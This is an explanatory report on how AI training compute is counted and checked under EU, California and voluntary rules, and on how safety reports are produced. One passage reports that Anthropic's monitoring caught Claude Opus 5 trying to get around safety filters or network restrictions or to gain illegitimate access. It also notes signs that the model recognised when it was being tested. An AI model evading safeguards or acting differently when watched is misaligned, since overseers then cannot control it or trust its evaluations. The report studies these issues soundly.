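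The Commission's test for whether a model is large enough for the formula to work looks like a mistake. A model passes if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would therefore pass with any input much shorter than 12 billion tokens, which is far longer than any realistic input. The test was probably meant to use the width of the model's layers, which is much smaller than the number of parameters.

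Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train if it has 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2.5 × 10^13 training tokens. If only a tenth of those parameters were active for each token, training would take about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's 10^25 threshold. Anyone who knew the total number of parameters but not the active share would overestimate the compute tenfold. The hardware-based formula doesn't have this problem, since inactive subnetworks use no chip time.

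### How closely do the two formulas agree?

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. The data came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The standard deviation is large for a ratio that averages 1.4. If Erben and colleagues always divided the larger estimate by the smaller, at least one pair must have differed by more than a factor of two. They cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two. The 23 models come from unusually open developers, so the average gap may be different for the most secretive companies.

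Recomputation could explain part of the gap. Storing every intermediate result of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again during the backward pass. A developer that recomputed the whole forward pass would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. A count based on the chips' actual activity would include this extra work, but 6PD would not. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of their counts because it saves memory without making the model more capable.

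The two methods can also agree only because they use the same calculation. One common measure of utilisation multiplies the number of tokens processed per second by 6P and divides by the combined peak speed of all the chips. If a developer puts that number into the hardware-based formula, the chips and the time cancel out and leave 6PD, which is the first estimate again. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can investigate large differences, but this would work only if the utilisation figure came from separate measurements.

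How much a factor of 1.4 matters depends on how the count is used. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, switching from the lower method to the higher one would look like less than three months of growth. The switch would hardly affect a ten-year chart, but it could easily reverse the order of two companies in the same year. For a compute threshold, the difference matters only for models near the threshold. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, which doesn't need great precision, but a developer just below the threshold may escape scrutiny altogether.

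### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. They don't have to calculate the figure with a second method, so the AI Office may never learn that another method would have given a different answer.

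The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. Suppose one method gives 100 and the other gives 140. If the provider reports 140 and the truth is 100, the error is 40, just inside the permitted 42. If it reports 100 and the truth is 140, the error is still 40 but the margin is only 30. A provider that doesn't know which estimate is right can report a figure in between, such as 120, and stay within the margin either way. This works if the larger estimate is no more than about 1.86 times the smaller. If the gap is larger, the provider has to find out which estimate is wrong.

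The margin also means that a provider could honestly report just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a model that used almost 1.3 × 10^25. A practical reason to tolerate this is that providers may have to estimate compute before training ends, when they don't yet know how long the run will last or how well the chips will perform.

### Which computation counts as training?

Choosing what to count can change the total far more than choosing a formula. The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This always includes computation that directly updates the parameters, as in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (where a model learns from scores for its answers).

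The compute used to generate synthetic data with other models also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by combining the weights of existing models, it must include the compute used to produce those weights.

Other computation may be left out:

- evaluations and red-team tests, which measure a model without improving it
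- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something
- the training of parent models in distillation, where a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation to save memory

These rules for cumulative compute apply only to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model is one. For any other model, training compute includes only the computation that directly updates the parameters. For example, two models might each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates. If one used another 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data, its total of 9 × 10^24 would be below the threshold, so its documented figure would be 8 × 10^24. If the other used another 3 × 10^24 for this, its documented figure would be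 1.1 × 10^25. A chart of the documented figures would exaggerate the difference between the models, showing 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24, because the counting rule changes at the threshold.

The exclusion for parent models is also hard to reconcile with the general rule, because a distilled model gets much of its ability from its parent. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with people from Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities while using only 3% as much compute as the parent's training. But a company may distil many models from one parent, and counting the parent's full training compute each time would give even small models very large compute totals.

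### Where the experts disagree

A recital of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues recommend excluding it when a developer could reuse the data to train other models. They compare such data to human-written data, whose production nobody counts. They also worry that counting it would treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that acquires similar data elsewhere.

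Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. A developer could move a good deal of computation out of the count if synthetic data generation were excluded. But including it often means guessing, because a developer that gets its data from another company's model has no record of the chips involved and may not know the model's size. Much of phi-4's data, for example, came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

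Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on that move. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the games were useful mainly for training that particular system at that point in its development.

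They are more lenient about combined models. By default, they would count only the largest model in the combination. If a developer merged ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total would be 10^25 FLOP. They admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. The Commission's rule on combined weights seems to require adding all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

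Numerical precision is another source of confusion. Some experimental models use one-bit weights, which greatly reduce the energy needed for calculations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. They divide 6 by the energy saving, about 38-fold, so the result reflects energy use rather than the number of operations. It would be a poor fit for the Commission's rule, which counts all operations equally whatever their precision.

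The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, the guidance that Google endorses, also counts all operations equally. It excludes recomputation and discarded versions of a model, and it allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. In many cases it recommends counting from the architecture because this is more precise. Erben and colleagues mostly recommend counting from the chips, because this is simple and reveals less about a model's design. But chip records don't show which technique used which operations, so this method works badly with a rule that excludes some techniques.

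The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the compute total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The total covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the bill's compute threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

| Question | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | California Legislature |
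|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but small items may be left out | Not named; presumably counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded if reusable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | May be left out | Excluded | Discarded versions excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training of a parent model | May be left out | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
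| Method | Any | Both, then an average | Either | Not specified |
| Tolerance | 30% of the reported figure | Items that total less than 20% | Approximations below 5% | None |

### One model, six totals

An invented example shows how these choices combine. A developer trains a dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

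The developer used 40,000 chips for 80 days, or 6.912 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the company's monitoring shows 38% utilisation. The hardware-based formula gives:

40,000 × 6,912,000 × 10^15 × 0.38 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

The second figure is 1.4 times the first, the same as the average gap in the JRC study. The two would match if utilisation were 27%. Both could also be correct if they count different things. If the developer recomputed the whole forward pass, the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations, and the work of relating tokens to one another could account for the rest of the gap.

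After this main run, the developer spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. It has also spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP generating private synthetic data on separate chips. These amounts are plausible because the reinforcement learning is a fifth of the main run's 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same share Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and the synthetic data is about 27%, close to the share for phi-4.

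| What the total includes | Main run counted from the model | Main run counted from the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Main run and reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.20 × 10^26 |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.10 × 10^26 | 1.40 × 10^26 |

All six totals exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold, and four of them exceed 10^26.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer should include everything in the bottom row. It could report either 1.10 × 10^26 or 1.40 × 10^26, because the higher figure is less than 30% above the lower one. It couldn't report 7.5 × 10^25, because adding the permitted 30% error brings that figure to only 9.75 × 10^25.

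The middle row is less clear. If the true total is 1.10 × 10^26, a report of 9.0 × 10^25 is within the margin even though it omits the synthetic data. A developer that left the data out on purpose would struggle to call this its best judgement, and its documented assumptions should reveal the omission. But if it made the synthetic data publicly accessible, it could legitimately exclude the 2 × 10^25, and the counted total would fall to 9.0 × 10^25 without any change to the model.

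None of this currently affects the developer's EU duties, but it would if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Under their counting rules, it would be unclear whether this model exceeds that threshold. The rules would exclude the synthetic data and average the two remaining totals. The study's main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two totals' product), which gives 1.04 × 10^26. Its annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives 1.03 × 10^26. Both are above the threshold. But the rules also let developers leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, and the reinforcement learning is small enough to qualify. Without it, the averages fall below the threshold, to about 8.9 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25.

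The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't determine what is lawful. A developer following it would probably arrive at a count of 9.0 × 10^25, since the guidance recommends the architecture-based method, excludes recomputation and doesn't mention synthetic data. The developer couldn't leave out the reinforcement learning as an approximation of less than 5%, because it accounts for far more than that.

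California's threshold is 10^26 operations, so the choice of count decides whether the developer has any duties under SB 53. The developer can't use 7.5 × 10^25, because the law explicitly counts reinforcement learning. It could argue that the right count is 9.0 × 10^25 and that the law therefore doesn't apply. The attorney general could respond that the law covers all operations used in training, including recomputation, which brings the total to 1.20 × 10^26. Or the attorney general could accept the architecture-based method but add the synthetic data, because the law lists what the count must include and doesn't exclude anything else. That total would be 1.10 × 10^26. The law's text doesn't settle either argument or provide a margin of error.

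California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If the legislature then decided that compute used to generate synthetic data counts, a developer that had relied on the 9.0 × 10^25 total would come under the law without training a new model.

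## Can anyone outside the company check a compute figure?

For now, outsiders mostly have to estimate which developers are above California's 10^26 threshold. Many of these estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database lists more than 3,000 models.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch AI records it. If not, Epoch AI estimates one, using a method that depends on what else the developer has disclosed. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, says the researchers prefer to work from the model and its training data, because working from the chips usually means guessing their utilisation.

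ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI built in 2020, shows how much guessing this can involve. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took about 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. It didn't give the numerical precision or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

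Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large training runs. At 50%, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22.

Sometimes outsiders can estimate compute only from what a model cost to train. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

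If even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. They use each curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question, then take the median across benchmarks. Newer models get better results from the same compute, so the researchers fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

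They tested this method by hiding compute figures they already had and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they also gain performance from computation they do while answering. Many of the leading models since o1 have been reasoning models, so the method now covers less of the frontier.

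Each entry in the database has a confidence grade. There should be a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of about 31 of a "speculative" one. Even the best grade is often too imprecise for a legal threshold. If a "confident" estimate is between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, the model could be above or below 10^26. For a "speculative" estimate of 10^26, the range is from about 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, to about 3 × 10^27.

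Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while California's law includes it in the total. A model could therefore be below 10^26 in the database's main column but above that under the law's definition.

### Grok 4, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of compute, 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. It calculated the electricity and cost figures from the chip-hours, so they are not independent evidence for the compute estimate. It based the chip-hours on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Much of this rests on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague, and it warns of significant uncertainty.

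The compute and the chip-hours don't quite match either. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 246 million hours at 30% to 50% utilisation would give 2.7 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 56% utilisation, or some training with 8-bit numbers. But all of these totals are well above California's threshold.

GPT-5 is a harder case because every earlier GPT had used more training compute than the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to reason through problems. New techniques let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2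 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Applying these techniques at GPT-4.5's scale would probably have required more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage.

This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 therefore depends on what the count includes.

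Outsiders have much less information about the closed models of 2026. In late September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. Epoch AI also says the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, the largest run by then would have been six or seven times as large as Grok 4's. Online commentators have guessed that some closed 2026 models took more than 10^27 FLOP, but they infer this mainly from the available hardware, not from developers' disclosures.

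Grok 4 probably ranks first largely because xAI has said so much in public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s, the least of the five developers it covers, while OpenAI had about 1.74 million. Other companies may well have done larger runs than Grok 4's and said less about them.

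### Has any model crossed California's threshold?

The Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution, two American think tanks, disagreed on whether any model had crossed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's figures show how easily such a disagreement can arise.

Among the earlier models, Grok 3 is the best candidate for having exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI considers it the first model to do so, lists it at 4.6 × 10^26, and marks the estimate as high-precision. If the true figure is within a factor of three of that, it is at least 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that estimate speculative. Epoch's researchers worked from the likely size of an earlier, smaller Claude model and got a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold.

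Two of Epoch AI's estimates lead to different conclusions about whether GPT-4.5 exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a study of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly by analysing satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30%, the low end falls just below 10^26. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, since Epoch AI says it has better evidence for the cluster and the duration than for the compute total. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably above the threshold, although the list's figure is below it.

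The answer is probably yes, but it depends on accepting outside estimates, since California doesn't make developers publish their compute totals. A company that publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53 implies that it has crossed the law's 10^26 threshold or plans to, but companies also publish frameworks for other reasons. Disputes over who has crossed the threshold should matter less as more models move well past it, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 will be above it by the start of 2027. Disputes will remain for models near the threshold, as they have in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out being above.

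### What an independent check would need

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) examined the EU's rules, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements. All three relied on compute figures from the developers, and none had set up an independent technical way to verify them. The finding doesn't cover California's rules or those of other countries. Several kinds of check are possible in principle, and some are already used for other purposes.

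| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Access needed | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours for each customer, and probably whether the work was training | Which data the customer used; work on other companies' chips | Billing and technical data | Billing, service improvement and fraud detection |
| Power and chip counts | Roughly how much a company could compute | How much went into one model | Public documents and satellite images; meter readings for more detail | Epoch AI's estimates |
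| Developers' logs | How a declared training run took place | Whether there were other runs | Confidential records, and sometimes code and data | Mainly the developers' own work |
| Comparison with capability | Whether a claimed figure is wildly implausible | Errors smaller than a factor of several | Ability to test the model | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Counters in hardware | How many operations each chip performed | Which operations the law counts as training | Help from chip makers | Debugging; no tamper-resistant version in use |

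### Cloud providers' records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers play a role like that of banks under anti-money-laundering rules. A provider already knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It also has basic technical data on how the customer used the hardware. The paper argues that this is probably enough to estimate the compute of a large job and to tell training from inference, without looking at the customer's code. The provider would need access to the code and data to confirm which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

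Telling training from inference would help most in checking a compute figure, but the evidence that this can be done is promising but limited. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who don't want to be recognised. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads its training over several providers.

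How well an outsider can check a compute figure also depends on who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so another company holds records of their use. Google and Meta have their own data centres, so their records would come from the same company that made the claim. Cloud providers may not be neutral either. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They would apply the same rules to providers that are part of an AI company or closely tied to one, but someone would still have to check those providers' records.

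President Biden's 2023 order called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The order didn't cover American customers, and President Trump revoked it before anyone could learn how accurate the reports would be.

### Power and chip counts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in three months at 40% utilisation, so the site should be visible if all the chips are in one place.

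An outsider can know that a data centre exists without knowing what its chips were used for. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but its researchers traced the ownership of 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Electricity meters could show when a site was busy, but Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. There is no published figure for how often a check based on power would raise a false alarm.

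The bigger difficulty is dividing a company's compute among its uses. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in less than two days and about 5 × 10^27 in three months. But OpenAI used only about half its compute in 2025 for research and development, and the rest for inference for its products. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three companies for which it had data, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much compute went into a particular model.

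Chip counts are more useful for ruling out very large claims. The news site Transformer reported an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A claim of 10^27 at that time would have deserved suspicion, because the run would have used at least 40% of the company's chips while it also had products to run. The chip count could not have shown whether a claim of 10^26 was true, because OpenAI had more than enough chips for a run of that size.

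### Developers' logs

The developer's own records are the most direct evidence. They can show when a run started and stopped, how many chips it used and how fast it processed its data. With those measurements, an auditor could compare the compute count from the chips with the count from the model.

Logs can contain mistakes or false entries, so some proposals would have an auditor repeat a sample of the declared training and compare the results with the company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, and three include such reruns. Four include cryptographic proof of training, which would let a company show what it ran while revealing less about its methods. Ansari lists cryptographic proof among the least mature technologies.

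Reruns would require unusually deep access, since the auditor needs the code, the data and suitable chips. They also test only the training that a company has declared. If a developer leaves out an earlier stage, such as generating synthetic data, the rerun could match the main run perfectly and still not reveal the omission. To find it, the auditor would also need to account for how the company used its other chips.

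The EU's AI Office can request a provider's documentation and find errors in the reasoning, such as the wrong peak speed for a chip, but the numbers still come from the provider.

### Comparing the claim with the model's abilities

Anyone who can test a model can compare its scores with those of models whose compute is known, without the developer's cooperation. But with an average error of a factor of 2.2, the comparison can't detect a violation of the European Commission's 30% margin. It might catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

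Comparing scores is also better at detecting understated compute than overstated compute. If a model scores far above others with the same claimed compute, the developer may have understated the figure or found a better way to train. A score far below the others is weaker evidence of overstatement, since the developer may have used its compute badly. Because newer models get better results from the same compute, an honest figure for a new model can look too low when compared with older models. GPT-5 is an extreme case. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so comparing their scores would have suggested that it took more compute, when it probably took less.

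### Counters built into hardware

According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100s already contain counters that help engineers find faults by tracking floating-point operations, memory use and power. Software can access the counters through the chip's firmware, and Nvidia didn't design them to resist tampering. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud provider, but not for countries that distrust each other.

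*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that would monitor each AI chip and check specific claims, such as the number of operations in a training run that used many chips. A secure enclosure would show whether anyone had tampered with the hardware. The design would be open to inspection, and developers could prove a claim without handing over their code or data. For regulators, this would be a big improvement on estimates because the count would come from the hardware rather than the company.

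The changeover would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to build the processor into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure. The paper's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development.

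Better counters wouldn't resolve disagreements about what the law covers. In the invented example above, a secure counter could confirm that the main run used 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but not whether California's law counts the ones from recomputation.

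## How are safety reports produced, and how well do they match practice?

A secure counter could one day replace a developer's own compute figure, but a safety report is harder to replace because the developer usually runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish.

### Who writes the reports

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the company's procedure in some detail. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

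Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. Staff test several saved versions of the model during training, then the version they intend to release. The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is nearly 200 pages long. According to that *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. If a model doesn't advance the frontier, the company sometimes skips the most laborious evaluations, such as experiments on how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks.

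Since February 2026 Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model it thinks poses significant extra risk. The company's specialists write the draft and other employees review it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

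The people who approve the risk report also make the decision it is supposed to justify. Anthropic does give the unredacted report to most of its staff, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. That makes an outright lie risky for the company, but it wouldn't correct a misjudgement that most of the staff share.

Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and its redactions are so heavy that readers can't judge the conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases. About once a year, an outside body also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

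Other companies divide these responsibilities differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, criticised OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for letting company leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The index's reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

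### How an honest report can be wrong

Test results are usually the easiest claims to check. In one test, Opus 5 wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 attempts. An outsider with the same test could repeat this, but would need the version of the model that Anthropic tested, which lacked its normal safeguards.

An accurate test result can still be misleading if the testers didn't get the model to perform at its best. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic saw elevated signs of this in Opus 5, though it doubts that they changed its overall conclusions.

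Other tests become too easy. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks to show that they could not yet speed up its research dangerously. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so the results can no longer rule out that level of capability.

Descriptions of a company's processes are harder to check. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain access to a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but only Anthropic has the logs. The figure could be correct and still understate the problem if the monitoring misses some cases. A tiny percentage can also amount to many outputs, since 0.01% of 100 million would be 10,000.

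Outsiders can check a promise only if its terms are specific. They can tell whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report in the past six months, but not whether it has made a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguards. Companies also sometimes misstate their own promises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first said the company had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic soon changed this to all future *frontier* models, to match its original promise. A reader relying on the first version might have wrongly accused Anthropic of breaking its commitment.

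Overall risk ratings are the hardest claims to check because they combine test results with judgements about things nobody has measured. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had become difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 5 hadn't crossed the current version of that threshold partly on internal productivity measures, most of which it keeps secret for competitive reasons.

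*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and candid but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The essay claims only that Anthropic was more confident than its methods allowed, not that the model is unsafe.

### The promises to the White House

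In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the commitments with what all 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

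Two researchers independently scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only information the companies had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Agreement was lower than the transparency index's 89.4%, partly because the promises were vaguely worded. One promise was to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

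OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average score is 53.3% in the paper's results and 54% in its abstract, but the printed company scores average 52.5%. The most likely explanation for the 52.5% is a misprint in Adobe's score, because the average would be 53.3% if Adobe had scored 50% instead of the printed 36.7%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other results. Eleven companies scored zero and three met two of the three criteria. Even if the other two companies had also met two, the average would have been 20.8%.

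A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, as in the transparency index. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies may have security reasons for saying little, but at least one earned the point on each security question.

A high score can be just as misleading. The companies' best average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got these points automatically because they didn't make models that produce audio or images.

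The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members may have safer practices or may just document them better. The Forum has published guidance to help companies meet commitments like these. The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so a company that had always tested its models thoroughly would get the same score as one that started because of its promise.

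### The Seoul promises and the AI Safety Index

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and that 11 other companies had similar ones by early 2026. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, so at least eight still had no such framework a year after the deadline. One was China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, its name at the time. The Future of Life Institute found that it still had no published framework in mid-2026.

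It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its published framework. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers this question among many others. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, from A+ to F, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

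| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not included | F | 0.33 | No |

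The five companies that answered the Institute's survey got the five highest scores. They may be safer, but the survey also gave the experts more evidence about them, and answering it was one of the indicators. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition, so some of its fall from D to F may reflect missing information.

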